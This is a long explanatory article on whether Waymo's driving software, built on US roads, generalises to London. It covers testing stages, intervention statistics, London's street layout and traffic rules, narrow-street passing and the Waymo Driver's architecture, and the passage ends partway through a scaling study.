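# Waymo in London: how far a driving system trained in US cities carries over to British roads

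## What did Waymo claim about London in April 2026?

Waymo is an American company that runs an app-based taxi service using cars with nobody in the driver's seat. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In mid-April 2026 the service covered 11 US cities and gave over 500,000 rides a week, according to *Waymo starts autonomous drive testing in London* (Leggett, 2026). It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas in the first half of September. By October Waymo (2026) was reporting 270 million autonomous miles, meaning miles driven by its software.

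Waymo calls its driving system the Waymo Driver. It consists of cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), an onboard computer, software that turns sensor readings into steering and braking, and high-definition maps of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals that Waymo prepares before a car drives itself down a street. The software began as many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for detecting when a light turns green. Over the years Waymo has moved to fewer, larger foundation models, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to several tasks.

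Waymo built nearly all of this for American roads. In October 2025 it announced plans to offer rides in London during 2026 "with no human behind the wheel". It was already driving in Tokyo, but London was its first city in Europe.

### The stages of testing

Waymo enters a new city in stages that differ by who or what drives the cars. Sky News' *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'* (2026) described the London plan in January, when people were driving around two dozen Waymo cars on the city's streets.

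In **manual driving**, a trained person drives the test car while its sensors record. Waymo uses the recordings for mapping and as data about local traffic. The software does not control the car at this stage, so the number of manual miles indicates how much data Waymo has gathered but does not measure how well the software drives.

In **supervised autonomous driving**, the software steers, accelerates and brakes while a safety driver, whom Waymo calls a "specialist", sits at the wheel, ready to take over. Each takeover is called an intervention. This is the first stage at which anyone can observe how the software handles the real streets, and the intervention rate is an obvious but crude measure of its performance.

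In **rider-only driving**, nobody sits at the wheel, but the trips may not be open to the public. In Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, Waymo planned to offer the first rider-only trips to employees and later ones to the public. Humans can also still be involved remotely. Waymo's chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, told Koopman in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* that a car at an emergency scene can query a remote operator about whether the person waving it through a red light has the authority to do so.

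Waymo has been through this sequence often enough to treat the last step as ordinary. It said so in November 2025, when it began rider-only driving in Miami and named four more cities to follow within weeks (Waymo, 2025).

### The announcement and the post

On 14 April 2026 Waymo (2026) announced that it had started "autonomous driving with trained specialists behind the wheel" in London, moving from the manual stage to the supervised one. The company said that it had already tested the Waymo Driver on a closed course, that local professionals had driven tens of thousands of miles on London roads, and that its engineers had used this driving to train the system in a simulated London. It still aimed to open a fully autonomous service that year.

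The software had started driving a little before the announcement. Carroll (2026), in *Autonomous robo-taxis now driving themselves on British streets*, reported that the change came within the "past few weeks". Accounts also differ on when the manual stage began. Carroll says people had been driving the cars in London since the previous autumn, while Leggett says manual driving started in December. Perhaps the cars arrived some weeks before the systematic driving began. Either way, Waymo's cars were driven manually in London for at least three months before the company announced that the software was in control.

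In the announcement, Waymo wrote that its methodical approach "ensures the Waymo Driver safely generalises to new environments". Waymo was attributing safe generalisation to a process of local driving, then simulation, then supervised tests.

The better-known phrase came from a LinkedIn post by Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive. The news outlet Semafor reported him as saying that the company's core driving AI was "generalizing very well", quoting only those three words. In the same sentence, Semafor added its own contrast between London's "medieval layouts and narrow, winding streets" and the "largely grid-based US cities" where Waymo started. Other journalists have used the same image, as in The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026), which describes the medieval street plan as a maze. Dolgov's quoted words don't mention any type of street,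 though Semafor's sentence could give the impression that he was praising the software's performance on medieval streets in particular.

Dolgov had used nearly the same phrase while Waymo was preparing to open in Atlanta, calling the system's driving there another encouraging datapoint on "generalizing well across geos" (geographical areas). In both remarks, Dolgov treats a new city as further evidence that the system generalizes. London is a harder test than Atlanta, if only because traffic there drives on the left.

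### What it means to generalise

Engineers train a driving model by adjusting it until its outputs fit a very large number of examples. Fitting the examples is the easy part, because a model could do that by memorising them. The important test is how it performs in new situations, and a model that does well in them is said to generalise.

Suppose engineers train a model on Phoenix traffic from January to May and test it on Phoenix traffic in June. Every scene in June is new, but the lane widths, signals and driving habits are the same. A test in London would be harder because those conditions change too. Things that were rare in Phoenix are common in London, and some patterns the model learned are reversed. For example, oncoming traffic passes on the right instead of the left. Researchers call this difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use "domain shift".

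Domain shift usually lowers a model's performance, but how much depends on what the model has learned. A model that has in effect learned "stop when a light in this position is red" is likely to fail when the light is somewhere else. One that has learned how moving bodies behave near each other loses little, because a cyclist in Hackney obeys the same physics as a cyclist in San Francisco. Training on several cities pushes a model toward learning these more general patterns, since a rule that holds only in Phoenix will fail on the data from Austin. Panigrahi made this argument to Koopman, saying that Waymo's models improve as their data becomes more diverse. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect has to be measured.

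### Three quantities that would make the claim measurable

"Very well" needs a scale. Three quantities supply one, and all three start from the system's performance in its home cities.

The **initial gap** is the loss of performance in a new city before the system has used any data from that city. The **adaptation work** is the local driving, mapping, simulation and engineering done to reduce that gap. The **remaining gap** is any loss left afterwards.

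An example with invented numbers shows how they relate. A system's performance is measured by its intervention rate, which is 0.1 per 1,000 miles at home and 2 per 1,000 miles in a new city. After its makers drive 50,000 miles in the new city and use the data they collect to improve the system, the rate there falls to 0.15.

| Invented example | Interventions per 1,000 miles | Miles per intervention | Rate compared with home |
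|---|---|---|---|
| Home cities | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| New city, no local data | 2 | 500 | 20 times |
| New city, after 50,000 local miles | 0.15 | about 6,700 | 1.5 times |

The initial gap is 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 interventions per 1,000 miles. On arrival the system needs help twenty times as often as at home, so what it learned there has carried over rather badly. The remaining gap is 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05, so adaptation has removed 1.85 of the original 1.9, or about 97%. Adaptation took 50,000 miles of driving, plus all the work that mileage does not measure. A hundred cars covering 100 miles a day would drive that distance in five days, so the maps and the engineers' time may well account for most of the effort.

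The makers of this imaginary system could honestly say that it generalises poorly, citing the twentyfold figure, or that it generalises very well, citing the 97%. A safety regulator might care only about the last row, where the system still needs help 50% more often than it does at home.

The gap before adaptation is also much easier to detect than the gap that remains afterward. In its first 5,000 miles in the new city, the unadapted system would need about 10 interventions, compared with 0.5 at the home rate. Over a further 50,000 miles, the adapted system would need 7.5 on average, compared with 5 at the home rate, and chance alone would produce 8 or more at the home rate about one time in eight. The makers would need something like 300,000 miles to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A few weeks of supervised driving can therefore show that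 a system is not failing badly in a new city, but it takes far longer to show that the system is as good there as at home.

Intervention rates have weaknesses that more mileage does not fix. A nervous safety driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, and easy routes at quiet hours make the system look better than it is. The US rate also depends on which roads are included. Robinson (2026), in *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*, reported in November that the company had temporarily stopped driverless operation on motorways across the country after a spate of incidents. Such a change alters the mix of roads in any US average. A fair comparison between cities would need to keep the type of road, the time of day and the rules for taking over as constant as possible.

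### What "generalizing very well" could mean

On the most ambitious reading, Dolgov was describing a small initial gap, meaning that software from US cities drove competently in London with no local preparation. This is hard to establish from the road tests because Waymo had already collected its manual miles and trained the system in a simulated London before the software first controlled a car on a London street. The safety drivers that spring were therefore observing a partly adapted system. Waymo could still have measured the initial gap by running the unadapted software on the recordings from the manual stage and checking where its choices went wrong, but the announcement included no such comparison.

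He may instead have meant that London took little work, or less than Waymo had expected. This fits how the company talks about its expansion. Waymo said in 2025 that in every new city it compares the system's driving with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities and refines the AI where needed. CleanTechnica's *Waymo's Rollout In 5 New Cities Begins Today* (2025) highlighted Waymo's remark that these local nuances "are becoming fewer with every city", which implies that each new city needs less adaptation. But the remark was based on American cities such as Miami, Dallas and Houston, and the trend may not continue in Britain.

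A third possibility is that the adapted system was already driving about as well in London as in US cities. This would matter most to future passengers, but it is also the hardest possibility to support after a few weeks of supervised driving, for the statistical reason given above.

If Semafor's paraphrase is faithful, the words "core driving AI" narrow the claim under any of these readings, because the Waymo Driver is more than its AI. Waymo itself insists on the difference. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios in August that better AI cannot fully make up for inadequate sensing or a lack of detailed maps. The central models might carry over to London almost unchanged while the maps have to be made from scratch and other parts need local work. In June Panigrahi told Koopman that the sound of sirens and the meaning of solid and flashing lights, for example,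 change from city to city.

Waymo published no measurement that would settle which reading is right. Most of the figures in the April announcement were from the US, including 170 million autonomous miles and 92% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers. The only London figure was the tens of thousands of manual miles, which measures part of the effort of adapting the system, not the results. Waymo did not give the number of supervised miles, an intervention rate or a comparison with a US city, and Semafor reported no figure alongside Dolgov's phrase.

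The phrase is still some evidence of how the software drove in London. If Waymo followed its own routine, it had compared the London driving with a baseline, and Dolgov was in a position to know the result. Waymo's decision to let the software drive in London traffic also suggests that it met some standard, though a modest one, since a person was sitting there to catch its mistakes. The public got a favourable summary of internal results from an executive with a service to launch.

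According to the latest public reports, Waymo had carried no driverless passengers in London as of early December 2026. *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) found that none of the three approvals needed was complete as of late August, and *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) ruled out a launch before the new year.

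## How does driving in London differ from driving in Waymo's US cities?

London differs from Waymo's US cities in its street layout, its traffic rules, the look of its roads and signals, and the behaviour of the people using them. Engineers can put much of the layout into a map, look up the rules and test whether the car obeys them, and collect pictures of unfamiliar signals. Behaviour is harder to prepare for because much of it follows unwritten customs.

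### Street layout

Journalists have mostly attributed the difficulty of driving in London to its street layout. Semafor contrasted London's medieval streets with American grids, and the Associated Press, in a report carried by The Durango Herald, described a "convoluted spiderweb" of roads going back to Roman times. This explanation can be checked against *Urban Spatial Order* (Boeing, 2018), which measured the street networks of 100 cities using the open map database OpenStreetMap.

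Boeing's measure of order starts from compass bearings. Each stretch of street between two junctions counts once in each direction, so a street running due north contributes a bearing of 0° and another of 180°. The bearings go into 36 bins of 10° each. If pᵢ is the share of bearings in bin i, the entropy of the network is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Entropy is high when streets run in every direction and low when they run in only a few. Its maximum, with all 36 bins equally full, is ln 36, or 3.584. A perfect grid fills four bins equally and has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.386. Boeing then rescales the result:

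φ = 1 − ((H − 1.386) / (3.584 − 1.386))²

A φ of 1 means a city's streets form a single perfect grid, and 0 means they are spread evenly around the compass. Miami's street directions have an entropy of 2.341, which gives a φ of 0.811. London's entropy is 3.566, almost the maximum, and its φ is 0.015.

Waymo carries passengers in 15 US areas: the 11 that Quartz (2026) listed in July and the four that opened in September. Boeing's sample includes all of them except Austin, San Antonio, Nashville, San Diego and Tampa. The last three rows of the table are irregular US cities outside those 15.

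| City | Order (φ) | Four-way junctions | Dead ends | Extra length from bends | Median distance between junctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.015 | 7% | 25% | 6.1% | 70 m |
| Miami | 0.811 | 41% | 7% | 2.3% | 97 m |
| Denver | 0.678 | 42% | 7% | 3.1% | 103 m |
| Phoenix | 0.586 | 17% | 19% | 7.3% | 97 m |
| Las Vegas | 0.542 | 17% | 23% | 7.9% | 86 m |
| Orlando | 0.481 | 24% | 12% | 6.4% | 100 m |
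| Houston | 0.425 | 31% | 13% | 4.5% | 96 m |
| Los Angeles | 0.348 | 27% | 17% | 4.8% | 110 m |
| Atlanta | 0.315 | 15% | 16% | 7.4% | 113 m |
| Dallas | 0.305 | 32% | 9% | 4.2% | 106 m |
| San Francisco | 0.278 | 45% | 9% | 3.3% | 94 m |
| Boston | 0.026 | 21% | 14% | 3.9% | 77 m |
| Pittsburgh | 0.018 | 23% | 17% | 5.4% | 94 m |
| Charlotte | 0.002 | 14% | 29% | 6.7% | 117 m |

*Junction and dead-end percentages are shares of all junctions and dead ends together. "Extra length from bends" compares streets with straight lines between the same junctions.*

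All ten of Waymo's cities score far above London for street direction. San Francisco, the lowest of them, is probably more grid-like than its figure suggests, because φ is high for a city with a single grid and lower for one with several grids set at angles. Boeing gives the example of Buenos Aires, where φ is 0.151 although 58% of nodes are four-way junctions. London also has the smallest share of four-way junctions in the table. Nearly all its other junctions must be three-way, typically where a side street meets a through road.

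"Winding" is a less accurate description of how London differs. Between junctions, London's streets are 6.1% longer than a straight line. Streets in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Atlanta and Orlando bend more, and Las Vegas has almost as many dead ends as London. A US city can have winding residential streets inside a grid of main roads.

Some US cities also have disordered street layouts. Charlotte scores lower than London for street order, Pittsburgh and Boston score only slightly higher, and all three are on Waymo's list of current and future locations. These cities still differ from London in other ways. Boeing warns against calling Charlotte the most "European" US city, for example, because its typical street segment is about 50% longer than the European average.

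"Medieval" also describes little of the area where Waymo is testing. Waymo names 19 London boroughs as well as the City of London, the old core. The boroughs include Ealing, Redbridge, and Barking and Dagenham, which are largely 19th- and 20th-century suburbs. *Road usage and infrastructure in London*, by Oladimeji, Storer and colleagues, counts 9,212 miles of road in the capital, 84% of it in the lowest classes, mainly residential streets and other minor roads.

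The compass direction of a street doesn't affect how hard it is to drive on, so φ matters to a driving system only through the street features that tend to go with it. Streets that meet at odd angles make it harder to work out which lane leads where and which signal applies to it. At a three-way junction with a poor view, the car may have to creep forward before it can see the traffic it must give way to. Short blocks leave less time between junctions. At 20 mph, a car covers London's median block of 70 metres in about 8 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for Phoenix's 97 metres. A good map supplies most of this geometry in advance. But Boeing did not measure street width, and a map can't supply the usable width of a London side street in advance because it changes whenever somebody parks.

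### Traffic rules

The Highway Code, the official guide for road users in England, Scotland and Wales, mixes law with advice. According to its *Introduction*, "must" marks a legal requirement, and anyone who breaks it commits an offence. Ignoring a "should" is not in itself grounds for prosecution, but a court may use it as evidence of liability. Waymo's engineers therefore have to decide how strictly the car should follow the advice. If it treated every "should" as absolute, it might often get stuck.

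Keeping left is the best-known difference, and perhaps one of the easier ones to handle because it applies on every street. In London, a right turn crosses oncoming traffic, and a car leaving a side road meets the nearest stream of traffic from its right. But a manoeuvre that is legal in the US can be illegal in Britain even when mirrored. In Phoenix, a driver may usually turn right on a red light after stopping. Flipping a recording of that manoeuvre gives a left turn on red, which is an offence in London. The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)* bans crossing the stop line at a red light, with no exception for turning traffic.

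British lights also show red and amber together just before green. Under the Highway Code's *Light signals controlling traffic*, the combination still means stop. American lights normally go straight from red to green, so the software needs to recognise an extra state. Mistaking it for amber alone would do little harm if the car is already waiting at the line, because amber also means stop, but treating it as permission to go would be dangerous. At a pelican crossing, a type of signal-controlled pedestrian crossing, a flashing amber follows the red, and drivers must give way to anyone on the crossing but may proceed if it is empty.

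Traffic goes clockwise around roundabouts in London, and drivers entering one give priority to traffic from their right. Roundabouts take up about 4% of London's strategic road network, according to Oladimeji and colleagues. A mini-roundabout may be little more than a white circle painted on the road, but drivers must still go round it, with less room and less time to signal. It serves some of the same purpose as the American all-way stop, but priority depends on position rather than on who arrived first. If cars reach every entrance together, each has another on its right, so the rule doesn't settle who goes first and one driver has to take the initiative.

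Drivers must not enter a box junction, which is marked with criss-crossed yellow lines, until their exit is clear. But a driver turning right may wait in the box if only oncoming traffic or other right-turning vehicles are in the way. To comply, the car has to see past the vehicle in front and identify what is causing the hold-up.

Access to bus lanes can also depend on the time of day. Under the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, most other traffic should keep out of a bus lane during its hours of operation, which appear on signs. The car needs to know those hours and detect when a new sign contradicts its map.

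Pedestrians in Britain may use any part of the road unless signs prohibit it, whereas many US states and cities restrict crossing away from marked crossings. Crossing an ordinary London street between junctions is therefore legal, although The Irish Times mentions the city's "jaywalking pedestrians". Waymo's cars have to treat people in the middle of the road as a normal and lawful part of traffic.

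A zebra crossing has black and white stripes and no traffic lights. Drivers must give way to a person who has stepped onto it and should give way to one who is waiting. The software therefore has to judge whether someone standing at the kerb intends to cross or is, for example, looking at a phone. A crossing with a central island counts as two separate crossings.

In January 2022 the government extended this approach to ordinary junctions. Its summary of the changes to *The Highway Code* begins with a "hierarchy of road users", which puts those most at risk in a collision at the top. Drivers turning into or out of a side road should now give way to people waiting to cross it, as well as to those already crossing. Cyclists going straight ahead have priority over traffic turning across them. On roundabouts, drivers should give cyclists priority and let them move across the car's path. Drivers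 should leave at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and 2 metres when passing someone walking in the road. If they cannot leave that much room, they should wait behind.

On narrow streets, a car that follows that last piece of advice may have to stay behind a cyclist for the whole length of a road while human drivers behind it grow impatient. The Code doesn't guarantee that those drivers will expect the car to stop for a person waiting at a corner, so the car also has to allow for being hit from behind.

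### Appearance

Some differences change how the road looks but not how the car should drive. For instance, a broken white line marks the centre of a British road, while American roads use yellow lines to separate opposing traffic. A model that had learned to identify the oncoming side from yellow paint would lose that cue in London, though it could still use the map and the movement of other cars.

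Traffic lights are also in different places. The British government's guidance *Traffic signals* puts the primary lights at the stop line, usually with a second set across the junction. American lights often hang above the junction or on its far side. The car has to match each light to the right lane without relying on the light's usual position. If the primary light fails, the car must obey the secondary one.

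Britain also lets drivers park facing either way on many streets during the day, whereas American rules generally require parked cars to face with the traffic. Seeing the front of a car on the left-hand side of a London street is therefore weak evidence that it is coming towards the viewer. Lidar and radar help because they can measure the car's distance and speed whichever end is visible.

Engineers can address most of these problems by collecting and labelling local examples. A few weeks of manual driving will record thousands of traffic lights, but rarer things, such as temporary signs at roadworks, take longer to collect. Some things need no adapting, such as the unit for speed limits, which is miles per hour in both countries.

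### The behaviour of other road users

In CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026), Alex Kendall said that London has more than ten times as many cyclists and pedestrians as cities like San Francisco, and more than ten times the roadworks. Kendall runs Wayve, a British company that develops rival driving software, and has a commercial interest in London seeming hard to drive in. The article gives no counts to support his figures, and the ratio would vary a great deal between streets. The claim that London has more of all three is believable, at least for central London.

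Predicting what a crowd will do gets harder faster than the crowd grows, because people react to each other. Five road users form 10 possible pairs, and 50 form 1,225. Software can ignore most of those pairs, but it first has to work out which ones matter. It also has to judge who is likely to step into the road. A car that stopped for everyone who legally could would hardly move on a busy shopping street, and one that assumed everyone at the kerb would stay there would sooner or later hit someone.

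People cycled an estimated 700 million miles in London in 2024, up from 400 million in 2010, according to Department for Transport figures collected by Oladimeji and colleagues. Cyclists and motorcyclists also filter, or ride between or beside lines of slow cars, and the Highway Code tells drivers to expect them on either side. A car in a slow queue must therefore check both sides before moving even slightly sideways, and before turning left it must check for a cyclist coming up between it and the kerb. Waymo's cars already encounter filtering in San Francisco and Los Angeles, because California lets motorcyclists ride between lanes, but there it less often involves bicycles, and traffic drives on the right.

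British drivers also often flash their headlights to let another driver go first, and raise a hand to say thanks. Under the Highway Code, drivers should flash only to show that they are there, and should never assume that a flash is an invitation to go. An automated car has to infer what a human driver probably means by a flash and still check that the way is clear.

Drivers' gestures may matter less than people assume. In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (2021), Lee, Madigan and colleagues studied drivers and pedestrians at several sites and found that people deciding whether to cross relied more on how a vehicle moved than on any signal from its driver. They also found some cultural differences. If the same is true in London, a car without a driver to wave people across loses little, provided it slows down in a way that people recognise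 as giving way.

### Two cars and room for one

All four kinds of difference occur together on a two-way residential street with parked cars along both kerbs. If the street is 7.5 metres wide and the parked cars take up 2 metres on each side, 3.5 metres are left for traffic. Two moving cars, each 2.1 metres wide with mirrors, need at least 4.2 metres, so only one can pass at a time. Where there is an empty parking space on one side, the width rises to 5.5 metres and the cars can squeeze past each other. Some older American neighbourhoods have streets like this too, but in London they are an ordinary part of driving.

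The law helps decide who goes first if only one side of the road is obstructed. *Cooperative Automated Driving for Bottleneck Scenarios in Mixed Traffic* (2024) distinguishes a "blocked lane", whose drivers must pull out round the obstacle, from a "free lane", whose drivers can carry straight on. Drivers in the free lane normally have priority but can give it up. Similarly, British drivers should give way to oncoming vehicles before passing parked ones on their own side. If cars are parked on both sides, this advice means that each driver should give way to the other.

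An automated car and a human driver approaching each other on such a street have different information and somewhat different jobs.

| | Automated car | Oncoming human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | The width left between parked cars; gaps long enough to pull into; the other car's speed and position; anyone behind; doors about to open | The automated car's speed and position; the nearest gap; cyclists or people between parked cars |
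| Predict | Where the cars will meet if neither slows; whether the driver will wait; whether a car behind will block the way back | Whether the automated car has noticed the problem; whether it is slowing to give way or for some other reason |
| Decide | Continue, pull in, wait or reverse, and how early to make the choice visible | Continue, slow down or pull in, and whether to trust the other car's apparent offer |

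The automated car must first find the places where passing is possible. *Scene Modeling of Autonomous Vehicles Avoiding Stationary and Moving Vehicles* (2024) does this by comparing two boundaries at each point x along the street. One is the boundary of the path the automated car needs to clear the vehicles parked on its side, y_av, and the other is the corresponding boundary for the oncoming car, y_mv. If y_av is greater than y_mv, the two paths overlap and the cars cannot pass at that point. Otherwise the point belongs to a "meeting gap". In simple cases, one car waits in a gap while the other comes through. In harder cases, a car has to pull into a space between parked vehicles or back up, which makes more gaps available.

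The next factor is timing. Suppose the two cars are 80 metres apart and travelling towards each other, each at 15 mph, or 6.7 metres a second. An empty space on the automated car's left starts 20 metres ahead of it and ends at 32 metres. The street has room for only one car from 32 to 62 metres, and for two beyond that. The oncoming car would enter the narrow stretch after 2.7 seconds and leave it after 7.2. The automated car would enter from the other end after 4.8 seconds, while the oncoming car was still inside.

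One of them must wait. If the automated car pulls into the space, it loses roughly 2.4 seconds, ignoring the length of the cars and braking and acceleration. If the oncoming driver waits at the far end instead, the automated car takes 9.3 seconds to get through, and the driver loses 6.6 seconds. Pulling in delays the two cars less in total, and the automated car should do it early enough for the driver to see the move and carry on without braking.

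In one German study, drivers showed such a choice almost entirely through how they moved their cars. *Communication Between Drivers in a Road Bottleneck Scenario* (Schuler, Quante and colleagues, 2022) analysed video of 100 meetings between two cars in Braunschweig, at a spot where widened pavements narrowed the road and neither direction had priority. Nearly all of the 838 signals it coded were in the car's movement, which included holding a steady speed or a straight line as well as braking or shifting to one side. It recorded a few hand gestures, three of which came after the cars had passed and probably meant thanks, and no headlight flashes. The driver who ended up going second usually reacted first, typically by slowing or moving towards the side of the road. Among the drivers who went first, 42% simply kept their speed and line.

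In 60% of the meetings Schuler and colleagues studied, the driver who arrived second went first, so a program that assumed "first come, first served" would have predicted the order wrongly more often than not. They suggest that a side road near one end may have contributed, because drivers coming from that end may have slowed down in case they had to give way to traffic from the side road. No rulebook would include such a local quirk, and a model trained on another street could easily miss it. The study covered one location in a country that drives on the right, so its percentages may not hold in Hackney, but drivers there probably also use speed and position as signals.

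An oncoming driver may therefore take an automated car's braking as an offer to give way. If the car slows because a cat has run out, the other driver may accelerate into the narrow stretch, and if the car then speeds up again, both end up in the middle. During the current tests, the oncoming driver cannot easily check by eye contact, because Waymo's London cars are Jaguars built for the US, with the steering wheel on the left. Anyone looking for a nod will usually look to the right-hand seat, where British drivers sit.

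Giving way can also fail. If both cars stop, each may wait for the other to move, and two automated cars following the same cautious rule could repeat this indefinitely. A cab driver told The New York Times, in an article that The Irish Times republished, about two autonomous cars that were stuck face to face near Tower Bridge until their safety drivers took over. The two cars have to act differently to end such a standoff. One could creep forward after a short wait of random length, or the car with the nearer gap behind it could always reverse.

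Reversing to let an oncoming driver through is a separate new problem. The automated car has to remember or detect the last space it passed, check that no cyclist has come up behind, and steer backwards between two rows of parked cars. If a van has pulled up close behind it, the oncoming driver must reverse instead. The automated car then has to recognise that it can only stay still and leave enough room.

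## How does the Waymo Driver work, and which parts carry over to a new city?

The Waymo Driver measures its surroundings, works out what is there, locates the car on a map, predicts what other road users will do, chooses a path and checks it. Some of this depends on physics, which is the same in London as in Phoenix. The rest depends on local streets, laws and habits, so it needs new maps, rules or training.

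### From sensors to steering

Dolgov has described an incident that involved most of these steps. A Waymo car was about to move off when a bus passed in front of it, hiding a pedestrian on the far side. According to the Financial Times' *How AI is powering the next generation of robotaxis*, the system detected the pedestrian's feet moving under the bus and predicted that the person was about to step out around it. 一凡 (2026), in *Waymo CEO on L2 to L4 Transition*, attributes the detection to lidar and adds that the car slowed and steered slightly aside to leave room.

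Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their reflections. A pulse takes 200 nanoseconds to reach an object 30 metres away and come back. Many of these measurements form a "point cloud", a three-dimensional outline of the scene. A few points from beneath a bus can be enough to show that something is moving there.

Lidar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, so the Waymo Driver uses cameras to identify colours and read signs. Radar sends out radio waves and measures an object's speed from the change in frequency of the echo. It also works in heavy rain, fog and dust. Microphones, which Waymo (2026) calls "external audio receivers", detect sirens and their direction, often before the emergency vehicle is in view.

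According to *Waymo tests robotaxis with a safety driver in London* (Awan, 2026), the Jaguars in London carry the fifth generation of this equipment. Electrek reports that this version has 29 cameras and five lidars, while the sixth, which Waymo began running without safety drivers in the US this year, has 13 cameras and four lidars. Waymo gives a sensing range of up to 300 metres for the London service and up to 500 metres for the sixth generation. If Waymo later moves London to the newer equipment, the software will receive different sensor data, and Waymo will have to repeat some of the testing.

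The software then combines the readings, a step engineers call sensor fusion. It matches lidar points to camera pixels to find the exact distance to a shape in the picture, and compares successive moments to work out how the shape is moving. Using several kinds of sensor also helps when one works poorly. For example, low sun may dazzle a camera but affects radar much less.

The system also has to work out where the car is. Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres between tall buildings, enough to place the car in the wrong lane. According to Automotive Dive, the system therefore matches live sensor data with Waymo's custom map to find the car's precise position. The map then supplies details the sensors may not have detected yet, such as a stop line behind a lorry or the lanes beyond a bend.

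The software predicts that the pedestrian behind the bus might stop, carry on in the same direction or come round the front, and it gives each possibility a probability. It then chooses a path for the car that takes these into account, a separate program checks the path, and the car steers and brakes to follow it. The cycle repeats many times a second. At 20 mph the car covers 0.9 metres in a tenth of a second, so after even a short delay the car would be acting on an outdated scene.

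### The foundation model

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the software behind these steps. The software's core is the Waymo Foundation Model, which has a fast part for perception and a slower part for interpreting unusual scenes.

The fast part, the Sensor Fusion Encoder, takes in camera, lidar and radar data and produces a list of objects along with "embeddings", which are strings of numbers that describe each object or scene. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains the advantage of embeddings. In early systems, a programmer decided what to record about a vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether it was indicating. With embeddings, the model learns during training which details help it drive.

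In a new city, a learned embedding can include details that a programmer in California might never have thought to record. For example, it can include whether an oncoming driver has flashed their headlights, if that helps predict what the driver does next. But the model can only learn this if its training data contains enough flashes, so even a flexible design still needs to learn from local driving.

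The slow part is a vision-language model (VLM), which handles both images and text. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and fine-tuned it on driving. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead, and the VLM can signal that the car should take another route or turn around, even though the lanes beside the fire may be clear. Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness to drive alone. If an answer took two seconds, a car at 20 mph would travel 18 metres in the meantime.

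Both parts feed the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car. Waymo trains the three components together, so the error signal from a wrong decoder output passes back through the whole network and adjusts the perception parts too. This is "end-to-end" training. Waymo researcher Dragomir Anguelov argues that the term describes a way of training and doesn't require a single component, though people often use it for a single network that goes straight from sensor data to steering.

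Waymo had tried something closer to a single network. In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) adapted a small version of Gemini to plan a path from camera images, the car's recent positions and a command such as "turn left". The model wrote the car's future positions as text and used no lidar, radar or high-definition map. On nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, the best version's planned path was on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's over the next three seconds, against 0.33 metres for the best earlier system in the comparison.

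Hwang and colleagues developed EMMA partly for adaptability. They argued that hand-designed connections between modules may work poorly in new environments because engineers design them around particular scenarios. But EMMA needed too much computing power, and its spatial reasoning suffered because it could not use lidar or radar. Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single model of this kind is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. The current VLM resembles EMMA, but the Sensor Fusion Encoder works alongside it to improve speed and accuracy.

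The full foundation model is too large to run in a car. Waymo adapts it into large "teacher" models, then uses these to train smaller "student" models through a process called distillation. A recording of a driver waiting for an oncoming car shows only the choice the driver made, but a teacher might estimate a 70% chance of waiting and a 30% chance of going. In the usual form of distillation, the student learns to match those probabilities, which carry more information than the single outcome. The student may still lose some of the teacher's ability, especially in rare situations, so Waymo has to test the version that will drive in London and not just its teacher.

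Waymo adapts the same foundation model for its simulator and for a "Critic", which searches recordings for poor driving. Improvements to the shared model can therefore help with training and evaluation as well as driving. But a weakness in the shared model could also cause the driving model to make a mistake and the Critic to miss it.

The separate check on the chosen path is Waymo's main safeguard against errors in the driving model. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an onboard "validation layer" that compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Some of these limits are simple to calculate. For example, a car travelling at 30 mph and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 15 metres to stop, whatever the driving model predicts.

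Waymo describes this validation layer as independent and AI-based, but the layer may share information with the model it checks. The 2025 account says the model's explicit lists of objects and lanes help make validation possible. If the layer relies on the encoder's list of objects, it would also miss any cyclist absent from that list. Neither account explains whether the layer examines the raw sensor data directly, or what the car does after the layer blocks a path.

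Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo wants for the industry also favour Waymo, which has a head start. Waymo's experience of driverless operation makes Thirumalai's claim more credible, but the company has not published the tests behind it.

### What the scaling study measured

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues studied how prediction and planning improve with more data, larger models and more computing power. They used 447,000 hours of driving, all of it by humans, covering 5.6 million miles and including dense city streets and motorways. The paper names San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles as example cities.

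The models in the study took a simplified scene as input instead of camera images. The scene contained the positions and speeds of road users, the state of the traffic lights, and the road drawn as short line segments, each with a type and a direction. Given five seconds of history, a model predicted the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once. It predicted in small steps, much as a language model writes a sentence word by word, so that each road user's next movement could depend on what the others had just done.

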